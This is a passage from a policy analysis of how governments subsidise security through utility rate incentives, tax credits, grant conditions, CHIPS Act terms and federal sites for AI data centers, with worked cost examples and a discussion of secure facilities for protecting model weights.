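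FERC dropped the bonus in a single paragraph of the final order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Authorizes Targeted Utility Incentive Rate Options for Advanced Cybersecurity Investments* (2023) calls this the most significant change from the draft. FERC reasoned that operating expenses make up a large part of many cybersecurity investments, and that the regulatory asset alone would encourage spending "without unduly increasing costs on consumers". It did not estimate how much extra security either incentive would buy.

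The decision gave no added incentive to a utility that buys equipment or software outright, since those purchases already join the rate base and earn the ordinary return. Danly quoted Willie Phillips, FERC's chairman at the time of the final order, who had warned in writing the year before that anything less than the draft's incentives would probably be too little to make utilities act.

The bonus would have been modest. If a utility had bought a $10 million system, financed half of it with shareholders' money and depreciated it over five years, an extra 2 percentage points of return on the shareholders' half would have totaled about $300,000.

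American Electric Power, a large utility, suggested a smaller bonus of perhaps 50 basis points on all of a utility's transmission assets. For a utility with $5 billion of these assets, half funded by shareholders, the bonus would be worth $12.5 million a year. That would probably get managers' attention, but the bonus could cost customers more than the security itself.

### What a $10 million deferral is worth

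Suppose a utility spends $10 million on network monitoring that qualifies in full, and FERC lets it recover the money over five years with an 8 percent return. Customers repay $2 million a year, plus the return on the balance at the start of each year.

| Year | Opening balance ($ millions) | Repayment ($ millions) | Return at 8 percent ($ millions) | Customers pay ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
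| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.64 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.48 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.16 | 2.16 |
| Total | | 10 | 2.40 | 12.40 |

Most or all of the $2.4 million, which equals 24 percent of the cost, pays for the delay and is not a subsidy. The utility has to finance the $10 million until customers repay it. If its lenders and shareholders require 8 percent, the return just compensates them and the subsidy is zero. If they require 7 percent, the utility gains 1 percent of each year's opening balance, or $300,000 over the five years. That gain is worth about $257,000 at the time the utility spends the money, less than 3 percent of the cost. If they require 9 percent, the utility would be better off recovering the expense at once.

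The gain shrinks further when an expense serves the whole company. FERC allows an incentive in transmission rates only on transmission's share of the cost, a share that utilities typically calculate from wages and salaries. If that share is 15 percent, only $1.5 million of the $10 million qualifies, and the $300,000 gain falls to $45,000. FERC estimated that applying costs $7,280 and each annual report costs $3,640. An application and five reports would therefore cost $25,480, more than half the gain, even if nobody contested the application.

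A small incentive may still be worthwhile. An ordinary firm pays for its own security, so a 3 percent discount would barely affect what it buys. But a utility that can pass the whole expense on to customers may care little whether it buys more security, so a modest profit could persuade it to. Managers who want to report higher profits may also value the entire return on shareholders' money, not just the part above what shareholders require.

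### No applications in the first year

FERC estimated in the order that it would receive 50 applications a year. By September 27, 2024, more than a year after the rule took effect, no utility had applied, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

The firm offered four likely reasons. Most eligible projects cost only a few million dollars, so the return on them is small. The prequalified list is short. An opponent can contest an application, and the legal fees could exceed the incentive. Companies that sell at market prices would have to adopt FERC's complex accounting rules before they could apply. The arithmetic above supports the reasons about small returns and legal fees, particularly for expenses shared across a company.

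The lack of applications shows that utilities did not think applying was worth the trouble. Morgan Lewis took this as proof that the incentive was too low to encourage the investments Congress wanted, but utilities may have been making many of those investments anyway and recovering the cost through ordinary rates. In that case, a larger incentive would have attracted more applications without adding much security. A survey of what utilities spent on network monitoring before and after 2023 would help distinguish between the two explanations.

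There is little sign that interest has grown since. As of February 2026, the trade publication RTO Insider's index of articles on *cybersecurity incentives* listed nothing newer than the 2023 order. This is weak evidence, because reporters may ignore a small rate filing. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal regulations, still includes the rule, and FERC still explains on its website how to apply.

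Monitoring, one of the two prequalified items, may soon give fewer utilities an easy way to qualify. FERC (2026) lists a newer reliability standard, CIP-015-1, which aims to help utilities detect unauthorized activity on their networks and appears to overlap with that monitoring. A utility can't earn the incentive on monitoring that a standard already requires of it.

### Whether customers should pay extra

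Consumer advocates objected that a utility already owes its customers secure service and should not earn a premium for providing it. The American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by local governments, feared that the case-by-case route would reward utilities for routine good practice. The Michigan commission argued that if a measure materially improves security, FERC should consider making it mandatory. A mandate would require all covered utilities to adopt the measure, and customers would pay its ordinary cost without the premium.

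The objection is strongest for basic protections that any competent utility would buy. It is weaker for measures that mainly help other utilities, or that address new threats while a standard is awaiting slow approval. An incentive could get some protections installed a few years earlier, but FERC cannot tell which utilities needed the incentive.

The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel also complained that deferral costs customers more than paying the expense in one year. FERC answered that customers benefit from paying later. Whether a customer benefits depends on the interest rate they pay on debt or earn on savings. In the example, paying $12.4 million over five years is equivalent to paying $10 million at once for a household that borrows at 8 percent, and about $11.4 million at once for one that earns 3 percent on its savings.

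The association of public utilities and the California agencies proposed limiting the incentive to half of each expense. FERC refused because many of the expenses were already small. If no utility uses the incentive, it costs customers nothing, whereas an unsuccessful grant program can still spend its whole budget.

### Tax credits for security

A tax credit can help companies that have no regulator to approve their prices. In the 2008 farm law, Congress created a credit for businesses that made, distributed or sold agricultural chemicals, some of which can be used in explosives or illegal drugs. The credit, Section 45O of the tax code, covered 30 percent of what they spent on protecting the chemicals, including fences, cameras, locks on tank valves, background checks and computer security. It expired at the end of 2012.

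Congress limited the credit to $100,000 for each site, minus any credits from the previous five years, and to $2 million a year for each company. A site with no earlier credits reached its limit after spending about $333,000. An owner who bought a $400,000 fence would have received $100,000 instead of $120,000, and no credit for anything else bought for that site that year.

Unlike FERC's test, the credit did not require spending to be voluntary. A business could claim it for carrying out a site security plan, which federal rules already required at some high-risk chemical sites, or for a fence it had planned to build before the law passed.

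In the worked example from the section on why firms spend too little, the firm spends $10.8 million on security without a subsidy. A 30 percent credit with no limit would raise that to $13.9 million and cost the treasury $4.2 million, which is $0.74 of extra security per dollar of public money. A credit that covered only spending above $10.8 million would produce the same increase for about $930,000, or about $3.30 of extra security per dollar.

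The federal credit for research uses a version of this idea, rewarding spending above a base amount. Choosing the base is difficult. If the government uses a firm's past spending, a firm that has already bought good security receives less than one that neglected it and is now catching up. A firm that expects the credit to continue may also spend less this year to keep its future base low.

The Treasury considered tax incentives for cybersecurity in 2013, after President Obama ordered three departments to study ways to encourage companies that run critical infrastructure to adopt better defenses. That August, the White House listed the most promising options from the studies. The list included grants, insurance, limits on legal liability and the recovery of costs through regulated rates, but no tax credit. Companies could already deduct most security expenses from their taxable income, so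 a credit would have added to an existing tax benefit.

In 2018, Maryland introduced a tax credit for companies with fewer than 50 employees. It covered half the price of cybersecurity products and services, up to $50,000 a year for each buyer, if the seller was a qualifying Maryland company. From the second year, the state capped the total at $4 million a year, enough for 80 buyers to receive the maximum.

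The Maryland credit was limited to small firms, which are more likely to lack the cash for security, so it was better targeted than one open to every company. But it also promoted the state's cybersecurity industry. A buyer who found a better product in Virginia would have lost the subsidy by choosing it. If a firm switched to a local seller to get the credit, sales in Maryland rose, but the firm's security did not necessarily improve.

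### How they compare with grants

| | Grant | Utility incentive | Tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | An agency can choose the riskiest sites or best projects | FERC checks each application but does not rank them | Anyone who meets the definition can claim |
| Speed | Often months or years from application to payment | FERC must approve it, then recovery takes up to five years | Usually arrives with the next tax return |
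| Visibility in the budget | Congress votes on an amount | None, because customers pay through their bills | Appears as lost revenue, often with no yearly vote |
| Use to a loss-making firm | High, if it can raise the match | Depends on customers being able to pay | Little, until it owes tax |
| Payment for planned spending | Likely unless the agency can screen for it | Likely, though existing spending is mostly excluded | Very likely unless only increases count |

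Grants work better when a few sites pose most of the danger to the public, because only a grant agency can concentrate its money on them. A tax credit would suit many similar businesses that need the same inexpensive protections, where reviewing every application would cost too much. Even then, the government must define narrowly what qualifies, or companies will relabel ordinary purchases as security.

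A business that owes no tax can usually save an unused federal business credit for later years, but it still has to pay for a new fence now, and it may never earn enough to use the credit. The government can solve this by making the credit refundable, so that companies that owe no tax get cash. A refundable credit works much like a grant without a competition, and the tax authority has to judge whether each claim is for real security.

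The utility incentive makes customers pay, which is reasonable where they receive most of the protection. But electricity bills take a larger share of a poor household's income than a rich one's. Customers also pay for benefits outside the utility's area, such as warnings shared with other companies, while taxpayers elsewhere contribute nothing.

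## Conditions attached to the money

An agency that awards a grant can set terms for how the recipient behaves, whereas anyone who meets the definition can claim a tax credit. Some grant terms stop recipients from charging the government for things they would have bought anyway. Others require recipients to deliver the protection and keep it working. The rest serve other aims, such as supporting American steelmakers.

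| Condition | Aim | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Additionality | The owner pays it from money already budgeted for the project |
| Ban on supplanting | Additionality | The owner leaves the project out of its budget and waits for a grant |
| Limits on eligible costs | Additionality | The list includes things most owners buy anyway |
| Reimbursement after spending | Additionality | Receipts prove the purchase, not that the grant caused it |
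| Adopting a security standard | Performance | The owner meets the wording but attackers still get in |
| Reports and independent audits | Performance | They cover the accounts and never test the defenses |
| Keeping equipment in use | Performance | Nobody pays for repairs or staff |
| Repayment on breach | Performance | The agency never learns of the breach, or the owner has no money left |
| Purchasing bans and wage rules | Other aims | The same grant buys less |
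| Political conditions | Other aims | Owners refuse the money, or a court strikes out the condition |

Congress barred grant projects from using certain Chinese surveillance equipment because it feared spying, so the ban protects security even if it raises prices. The Davis-Bacon Act requires contractors on port grant projects to pay construction workers at least the local prevailing wage, which does nothing for security. If wage and steel rules together added 10 percent to the price of a $400,000 fence, a private operator and the government, splitting the cost evenly, would each pay $20,000 more for the same fence.

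Federal grants have no general ban on supplanting, or using grant money to replace existing funding, so the rule comes from the laws and notices of individual programs. The law behind the state cybersecurity grants, for example, forbids recipients to use the money to replace state or local funds, cover their required share of costs or pay a ransom. In a lawsuit over grant conditions, State of Illinois et al.'s *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that many grants can support only activities that a state does not already fund, and therefore typically pay for work that would not otherwise exist. That conclusion goes too far, because a state might have started paying for the work itself the following year.

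A ban on supplanting is harder to apply to a company, which has no public budget. An agency could instead pay only for spending above a base amount, as the research tax credit does. The base could be the company's security spending in the year before Congress announced the program, so that the company could not lower it to win a larger grant. That figure would become less useful as the company grew.

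### The federal rules for a company that takes a grant

The main federal rulebook for grants is Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2 CFR Part 200). It ranks below the law that created each program but above the terms of an individual award, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026).

The operator first has to read DHS's rules and its own award agreement to find out which parts of the rulebook apply to it, because agencies treat companies differently. Agencies must apply all of Part 200 to state and local governments and nonprofits. Under *§ 200.101*, which CustomsMobile reproduces, they may, but need not, apply subparts A to E to companies. Those subparts cover everything except the audit rules in subpart F. The Energy Department has extended the rulebook to companies with some changes, according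 to Syfert's *Applicability of 2 CFR part 200*. Other agencies replace the cost rules in subpart E with those for federal contractors.

Under subpart E, the boat must be necessary for the project and its price must be reasonable. A recipient cannot make a profit on the grant unless the award allows it. This stops the operator from adding a markup to the price of the boat, but not from keeping $300,000 of its own money that it had planned to spend on the boat.

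Where subpart D applies, the operator must keep its financial records for three years after submitting its final financial report, or longer if there is a lawsuit or an unfinished audit. It must keep records about the boat for three years after disposing of the boat. DHS, its inspector general and GAO can examine records that relate to the award and interview staff about them. An evaluator would also need the operator's wider security budget and earlier plans. The operator could argue that these have nothing to do with the award, so DHS would have to ask for them in the grant agreement.

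Public bodies and nonprofits that spend at least $1 million of federal money in a year need a Single Audit, which covers their accounts and their compliance with grant terms. Most companies do not need one, but they may face a narrower audit or a financial review instead (Larson, 2026, *How For-Profit Companies Can Determine Federal Assistance Audit Requirements*). HHS lets companies choose between an audit under government standards and a full Single Audit. It exempts companies below the spending threshold, but they must still open their records to federal agencies and GAO (eCFR).

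The boat counts as equipment. eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* defines equipment as an item that lasts more than a year and costs at least $10,000, or a lower limit if the company uses one in its own accounts. The operator owns the boat but must use it for the project as long as the project needs it, maintain it, protect it from theft and check it against the operator's records at least every two years. A $2,000 camera usually falls below the limit, so most of these rules don't apply to it, even if the grant pays for 200 of them.

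The government keeps a claim to the same percentage of the boat's current market value as it paid of the original cost. If the operator no longer needs the boat after eight years and sells it for $200,000, it owes the government $100,000, less a small allowance for selling costs. The rule recovers some public money when equipment can be resold, but security software may have no resale value.

If the operator breaks the terms, DHS can withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs, end the award or bar the company from future grants. It can also demand repayment of money it should not have paid. Because port grants reimburse spending, DHS can often refuse a claim before paying it, which is much easier than recovering the money later.

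The Trump administration wants to give agencies more power to end awards. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the rulebook, proposed letting agencies terminate a grant whenever they decide it is in their interest. Agencies could also suspend a grant for up to 90 days, according to *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion New Compliance Mandates*. OMB planned to finish the rule by October 1. Congress used the stopgap funding law to block it until December 11, according to BDO's *More Than a Funding Extension*. OMB was still arranging consultations with tribes in November, according to Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026).

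A wider power to terminate grants would help an agency stop a failing project, but it would also increase the risk for owners who have to spend first and claim reimbursement later. A port that had ordered half of a linked camera system might have to finish it without federal help or be left with cameras that don't connect to anything. Some owners would ask for shorter projects or not apply.

### The ban on one source of attack warnings

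In its 2025 notice for the state cybersecurity grants, DHS barred states from spending the money on membership or services from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which charges for its attack warnings now that it has lost its federal funding. DHS later lifted the ban. States and local governments can now use the grants for both, according to *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, published by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the nonprofit that runs the center and collects the fees.

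The ban made some budgetary sense because the money Washington had cut from the center could otherwise have returned to it through the states. But it was a poor way to ensure that grants paid for security that recipients would not otherwise have bought. A county could use its grant to buy monitoring from another supplier, even if it had already planned to pay for that itself, but could not use it for warnings from the center that it would otherwise have gone without.

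Lifting the ban on paying the fee with grant money may add protection in counties that dropped out because of the fee. A county that rejoins also helps the other members by reporting the attacks it sees. In a county that was already paying, the grant can replace the county's own money unless someone enforces the ban on supplanting. The change matters only to states that still have grant money to spend.

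### Immigration and election terms on security grants

In February 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem told DHS and its agencies to stop funding places that do not help enforce federal immigration law. In March, DHS began requiring recipients of all its grants to certify that they would help, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office. A group of states sued in May. Under the Supreme Court's tests for such conditions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, Congress must have clearly authorized the condition, and the condition must relate to the grant's purpose and not be coercive.

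On September 24, 2025, William Smith, a federal judge in Rhode Island, permanently blocked the immigration terms for the states that had sued. He called the way DHS had adopted them "wholly under-reasoned and arbitrary", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Immigration Conditions on Disaster Funds Blocked by Judge* (2025).

Five days after the injunction, DHS and FEMA cut the states' awards, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. Twelve states together received $250 million from the Homeland Security Grant Program, the main federal source of counterterrorism money for states and cities. That was 49 percent, or $242 million, less than FEMA had announced, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office. New York's award was cut by 79 percent. In December another judge in the same court ordered the government to restore the money, and the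 government dropped its appeal in May 2026.

DHS had also kept the immigration terms in its award documents, with a clause that would put them into effect if the injunction ended. Ocean State Media's *Judge accuses Homeland Security of bullying states into accepting conditions* reports that in October 2025 Smith accused the government of trying to "bully" the states into accepting the terms and ordered DHS to obey his ruling. The government appealed that November and dropped the appeal on September 1, 2026, according to *Illinois and Others Sued FEMA for Immigration Enforcement Demands for Funding*, a timeline by the immigrant legal aid group ILRC.

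By then DHS had written nearly identical terms for fiscal year 2026. It argued that the old injunction did not cover them and that the states were trying to expand it (Lotshaw, 2026, *Feds Say States Can't Use 2025 Order To Block Grant Terms*). The court disagreed and on November 9 enforced the earlier judgment against the new terms, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Blocks Trump Administration’s Latest Attempt* (2026).

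FEMA had added election terms to the Homeland Security Grant Program. It planned to withhold 20 percent of the money from states and cities until they met demands that included checking the citizenship of registered voters and replacing some voting machines with hand-marked paper ballots. Judge Amir Ali in Washington, D.C., struck out these terms on September 28, 2026. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump can't force election changes by blocking counterterrorism funds to states* that the judge found Congress had not authorized the terms and that they had too little to do with the purpose of the grants. More than $200 million was at stake. The ruling still lets FEMA pay to protect election computers from attack, according to RadarOnline's *Judge Blocks Trump Administration From Using Hundreds of Millions of Dollars* (2026).

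These grants exist to reduce the risk of terrorism, and the law requires FEMA to divide the states' portion by risk. The administration could argue that a government should not have to fund places that obstruct its policies, but the risk in New York stayed the same when FEMA cut the state's award by 79 percent and gave the money to other states. A state that accepts the terms also has to divert police officers to immigration work, so it may have fewer patrols even if it gains equipment.

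The rulings protect companies less than they protect states. Smith's injunction covers the states that sued, and the rule against coercion comes partly from limits on federal power over state governments. A private port operator could still argue that Congress never authorized a condition, but it would probably have to bring its own case, which few companies would do over a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars.

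### What the CHIPS Act asked of large firms

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build and equip semiconductor factories in the United States. The money is for production rather than security, but the program shows what terms the government can impose on very large firms.

A grant for a factory in Arizona can free up a company's own cash for a factory in China, so the act bars recipients from materially expanding chipmaking in China and other "countries of concern" for ten years, with exceptions for older types of chip. The Commerce Department's 2023 rule generally allows a recipient to raise the capacity of an existing advanced plant there by no more than 5 percent, or 10 percent for a plant that makes older chips. A company that exceeds these limits may have to repay its whole award. The government can enforce them fairly easily because a new production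 hall is hard to hide.

Companies that received more than $150 million also had to agree to share unexpected profits. If a project's earnings exceeded the company's forecast by an agreed margin, the company would pay the government part of the excess, up to 75 percent of the grant. This limits the cost of subsidizing a project that turns out not to have needed help. It also makes exaggerating need riskier for a company, because a low forecast may win a larger grant but makes a later payment more likely.

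The Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion in November 2024, to be paid as the company reached milestones in its factory projects. Intel had received $2.2 billion by August 2025, when the Trump administration turned the rest into a purchase of shares. Intel announced that the government would invest $8.9 billion, of which $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of the grant and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. The government would get 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9 percent of the company.

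Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, which made the stake worth about $10.7 billion that day. This was nearly as much as the $11.1 billion the government had committed, including the earlier $2.2 billion. The public's gain came at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, who were left owning a smaller part of the company.

In return, the government gave up some of its control. Intel no longer had to share profits from the original award, and Reuters reported that the amended agreement removed the project milestones. The agreement kept the limits on share buybacks and on expansion in certain countries. The government can now profit if Intel does well, but it cannot withhold the $5.7 billion if Intel delays a factory. The government also took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

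Shares are an even weaker substitute for conditions when the aim is security. A shareholder gains when the company cuts spending that mainly protects outsiders, so a government that owned part of a port terminal would earn more if the terminal dismissed some of its guards. The same conflict would arise if the government took stakes in AI companies in return for helping with their security. A government that wants both a return and better protection has to write the protection into the agreement separately.

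### When strict conditions backfire

Loose conditions let companies collect money for projects they had already planned. Strict conditions are meant to prevent this, but they can make it worse if they only add costs.

Suppose two companies are each considering a $10 million security project, and the government offers to pay half. One expects the project to prevent $12 million in losses, so it would build without help. The other expects to prevent $6.1 million, so it will build only with a grant. The table shows which of them would accept the grant under three sets of terms. The cost of compliance covers lawyers, auditors and paperwork.

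| Terms of the grant | Who accepts | Public cost | Extra security spending | Additionality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs $0.5 million | Both companies | $10 million | $10 million | 1 |
| Compliance costs $1.5 million | Only the company that would have built anyway | $5 million | $0 | 0 |
| Compliance costs $0.5 million and the agency excludes planned projects | Only the company that needs help | $5 million | $10 million | 2 |

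The heavier paperwork drives away the company that needs help, because it has only $1.1 million to gain from the grant. The company that would have acted anyway would save $5 million, so it will accept almost any requirement. A condition improves the program only if it is harder for that company to meet than for the one that needs help.

Such conditions are hard to write. FERC came close with its incentive for utilities, but none applied in the first year, perhaps as much because the returns were small as because the test was strict.

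Large awards can carry more conditions. In March 2023 the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, called some of the CHIPS terms unacceptable, but in November 2024 the company accepted an award of up to $6.6 billion. The average port grant planned for 2026 is about $475,000, so a winner that had to spend $50,000 on compliance would lose more than a tenth of the money. Agencies can add conditions as awards grow, as the Commerce Department did when it required profit-sharing only for awards above $150 million.

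Large companies also have more power to change the terms afterwards. The administration released Intel from its construction milestones nine months after the company won the award, because it wanted a share of the company more than it wanted the milestones enforced. A small port that falls behind schedule can ask FEMA for an extension but has little to offer in return.

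## Government sites and secure computing facilities for AI

The U.S. government has begun offering land on military bases and old nuclear sites to firms that build data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. An AI company that puts its computers on an Army base gets some of the protection of the base's existing fences, gates and armed guards without receiving a grant. Think tanks want the government to go further and build facilities that could protect model weights from the most capable foreign states.

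### How to value a guarded site

A government site can save a company money in several ways. The rent may be below the market rate. The base's guards may patrol the data center, and federal agencies may vet its staff or warn it about foreign spies. The company may also get its permits sooner. The value of this in-kind subsidy is:

in-kind subsidy = market price of the same land and services − what the company pays

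The company's payment includes anything it provides in place of rent. For example, the Army plans to exchange land for access to computing power, according to Task & Purpose's *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*. The table shows the value of one year of an imaginary lease, using invented figures.

| Item | Market price | Company pays | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | $2.0M | $1.5M | $0.5M |
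| Guards and fences | $5.0M | $1.0M | $4.0M |
| Staff vetting | $1.0M | $0 | $1.0M |
| Counterintelligence warnings | $1.0M | $0 | $1.0M |
| Computing time for the Army | – | $3.0M | −$3.0M |
| Total | $9.0M | $5.5M | $3.5M |

Some of these services, such as warnings from the CIA, have no market price. The table values those warnings at what the agency might spend on them, which could be far more or less than they are worth to the company. A company also can't easily buy protection against a foreign military. Task & Purpose cites a report that Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. A base might have defenses against drones, but a data center that serves the military might also be more likely to be attacked.

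The market price can also differ from the cost to taxpayers. If a patrol already drives past the site, guarding it may cost the Army almost nothing extra, even though the company would receive a service worth $4 million more than it pays.

As with a cash grant, the extra protection depends on what the company would have bought for itself. Suppose the company in the table would have spent $2 million on guards at a private site. On the base, it pays $1 million towards guards worth $5 million, so a $4 million subsidy adds $3 million of protection, a ratio of 0.75. If the company would have spent $5 million anyway, the subsidy adds no protection.

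Cheap land does little to reduce the total cost of a large data center. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates a center's land cost by multiplying its acreage by an average price per acre. The Army is negotiating with the investment firm Carlyle over about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas. At a hypothetical $100,000 an acre, that much land would cost $138 million. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $56 billion at the price of the project planned for Paducah, Kentucky, so free land would save less than 0.3 percent.

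Avoiding delay is worth much more to a company than the subsidy in the table, which would total $87.5 million over a 25-year lease. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its total value. A company may therefore choose a federal site mainly because it can open sooner. Faster permits are a subsidy, but they don't make the site more secure. An evaluator should also avoid counting their value twice, because land that already has permits and a power connection usually sells for more.

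### The land on offer

In April 2025 the Energy Department identified 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centers, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. It later chose four of them to develop first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah, and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Army started a separate program for its bases. The table shows the latest announced status of several projects.

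| Site | Selected company | Planned size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | Selected in July 2026, with completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Chosen for lease negotiations in July 2026 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Conditionally selected in March 2026, with first operations planned for fiscal year 2027 |
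| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Conditionally selected in March 2026, with first operations planned for fiscal year 2029 |
| Nine more Army bases | None yet | Not fixed | Proposals due by January 18, 2027 |

Private investors are expected to pay for the $100 billion Paducah project, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). Brookfield, an investment firm, estimates that 30 percent will go to construction, including the power supply, and the rest to equipment such as chips. The energy company NextEra will build and own the gas-fired power plant and batteries. In July, Brookfield was still discussing who would use the data center.

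Taxpayers will pay an estimated $17 billion by 2065 to clean up Paducah's old uranium plant. This work does not subsidize Brookfield if the government would have done it anyway. Cleaning Brookfield's part of the site sooner for the company's benefit would be a subsidy, and so would accepting liability for pollution that a private seller would have left with the buyer.

At Savannah River, the engineering contractor Amentum would provide about 2 gigawatts of power, at first from natural gas and later from nuclear. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that runs the site, stressed that it had not yet awarded a lease. In March 2026, the department announced a similar data center project at a former uranium plant in Portsmouth, Ohio.

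Companies that lease Army land for data centers must finance, build, run and decommission the facilities. Taxpayers pay nothing up front, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. Section 2667 of Title 10, which governs the leases, has long required tenants to pay at least the fair market value of the lease, in cash or in kind. If the Army values the land correctly, the rent itself contains no subsidy, and the company gains only from speed or protection.

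The Army offers 25-year leases, which it may extend, on the nine newer sites (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). It will reject any proposal for a data center without a power plant. The developer must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). This requirement saves the Army money if it would otherwise have bought its own backup power, and if meeting it is costly enough, the company could end up subsidizing the Army.

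Power is scarcer than land at most of these sites. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* examined 12 military and 17 Energy Department sites and found that nearly all would need major new energy infrastructure to support a gigawatt-scale data center, which would cost about as much as building the data center itself. RAND's earlier *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) ranked Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri highest among the department's sites. Neither was among the four that the department had chosen to develop first.

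### Why federal land does not protect model weights by itself

The announced terms for these projects mostly concern land, power and money. A guard at the gate can stop a burglar, but not a hacker who enters through the network or an employee with permission to copy the model weights.

Responsibility for security is also divided. At Paducah, the government owns the land and Brookfield will run the data center, while an AI developer that rents space there would own its model's weights. A 2026 draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, makes security a shared duty of data center operators, tenants and model owners, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. On federal land, the government is a fourth party. RAND recommended formal guidelines on who handles security and who bears the risk,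 which suggests that agencies have not settled either question.

In an essay on special zones for data centers, IFP argues that building in the United States allows American intelligence and security agencies to help protect AI systems from theft. But those agencies could also help a company on private land, and leasing land from the Army does not guarantee their help.

A lease gives the government a chance to demand better security before construction begins. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that building in protection from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. It also warns that current data centers are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. Agencies could write a security standard into the lease while the developer is still designing the building. NIST's draft guidance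 is voluntary, but its earlier guidance has often ended up in federal contracts.

AI companies could strengthen their defenses against weaker attackers years before the Paducah data center opens. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls against organized criminals and insiders, designed for companies to phase in within six to 12 months.

### Plans for a government-owned facility

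Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's scale of security levels, proposed government-owned SL5 data centers in an essay for IFP. The Defense and Energy departments would first conduct a feasibility study with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. They would find out whether existing buildings could be adapted, what legal powers the government needed and who should run the facilities.

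The government would then build small pilot facilities for inference (running trained models to answer requests), not for training new models. The pilots would test security equipment and handle sensitive government work. They could also house a model in an emergency if its developer realized after training that it needed stronger protection.

If the pilots worked, the government would spend tens of billions of dollars on full-scale centers, which it would run much as the Energy Department runs its national laboratories. Building in stages would let the government learn from a failed pilot before it committed most of the money.

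A 2026 report by IFP on the automation of AI research proposes a similar facility at SL4 or SL5. The Defense Department, intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centers such as RAND would prototype it. The report suggests that AI companies, chipmakers or large cloud companies could supply the pilot's hardware in kind. Private companies would then be subsidizing a government project, the reverse of the usual arrangement. In return, they would have somewhere safer to send a highly sensitive model.

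RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility that would divide its computer system into separate parts and control what could pass between them. Some connections would use data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A diode on the line that brings in the model's weights would prevent anyone from using that line to send them out. The model's answers would still have to leave by another route, so the designers would use mathematical proofs to check the rules for moving data between the parts.

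This protection would make the facility less convenient to use, with few outside connections, software that operators could not freely change, and strict limits on entry. RAND therefore recommends such a facility for national security, emergencies and pilot projects, not for general use. A company that changes its software every week to serve millions of customers could not easily work under these restrictions.

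### What the cost estimate covers

IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for an "enterprise-scale" version. The figures evidently come from RAND's study of secure inference centers, since IFP gives them alongside a quotation from that study expressing confidence in the design.

The design assumes that the center runs only trained models, uses computing hardware already on the market and operates for five years. RAND said it was highly confident that a facility built to its strategy could protect model weights for that period without any fundamental research breakthrough. But RAND was judging a design, and it still recommends detailed engineering and prototypes.

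The estimate does not cover training new models, which the design does not allow for. IFP gives only the totals, so readers cannot tell how much would go to chips, construction, guards or electricity, which makes a gift of hardware hard to value. If the totals include equipment, and equipment accounts for 70 percent of the cost, as at Paducah, donors could cover $194 million to $242 million of the larger version. If the totals exclude chips, donated hardware would reduce them by much less.

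The Paducah project's $100 billion would pay for 1.8 gigawatts, or about $56 million per megawatt. The last column shows roughly how much ordinary data center capacity each sum would buy at that price. Secure capacity would probably cost more. The $30 billion is an illustrative figure for IFP's "tens of billions".

| Facility | Cost | Ordinary capacity for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | $37–50 million | 0.7–0.9 megawatts |
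| Enterprise-scale version | $277–345 million | 5–6 megawatts |
| Full-scale SL5 centers | $30 billion | 540 megawatts |
| Paducah | $100 billion | 1,800 megawatts |

Even if RAND's figures exclude all equipment, $345 million would pay for the buildings and power supply for only about 21 megawatts of capacity at Paducah's prices.

### Whether the facility would arrive in time and be large enough

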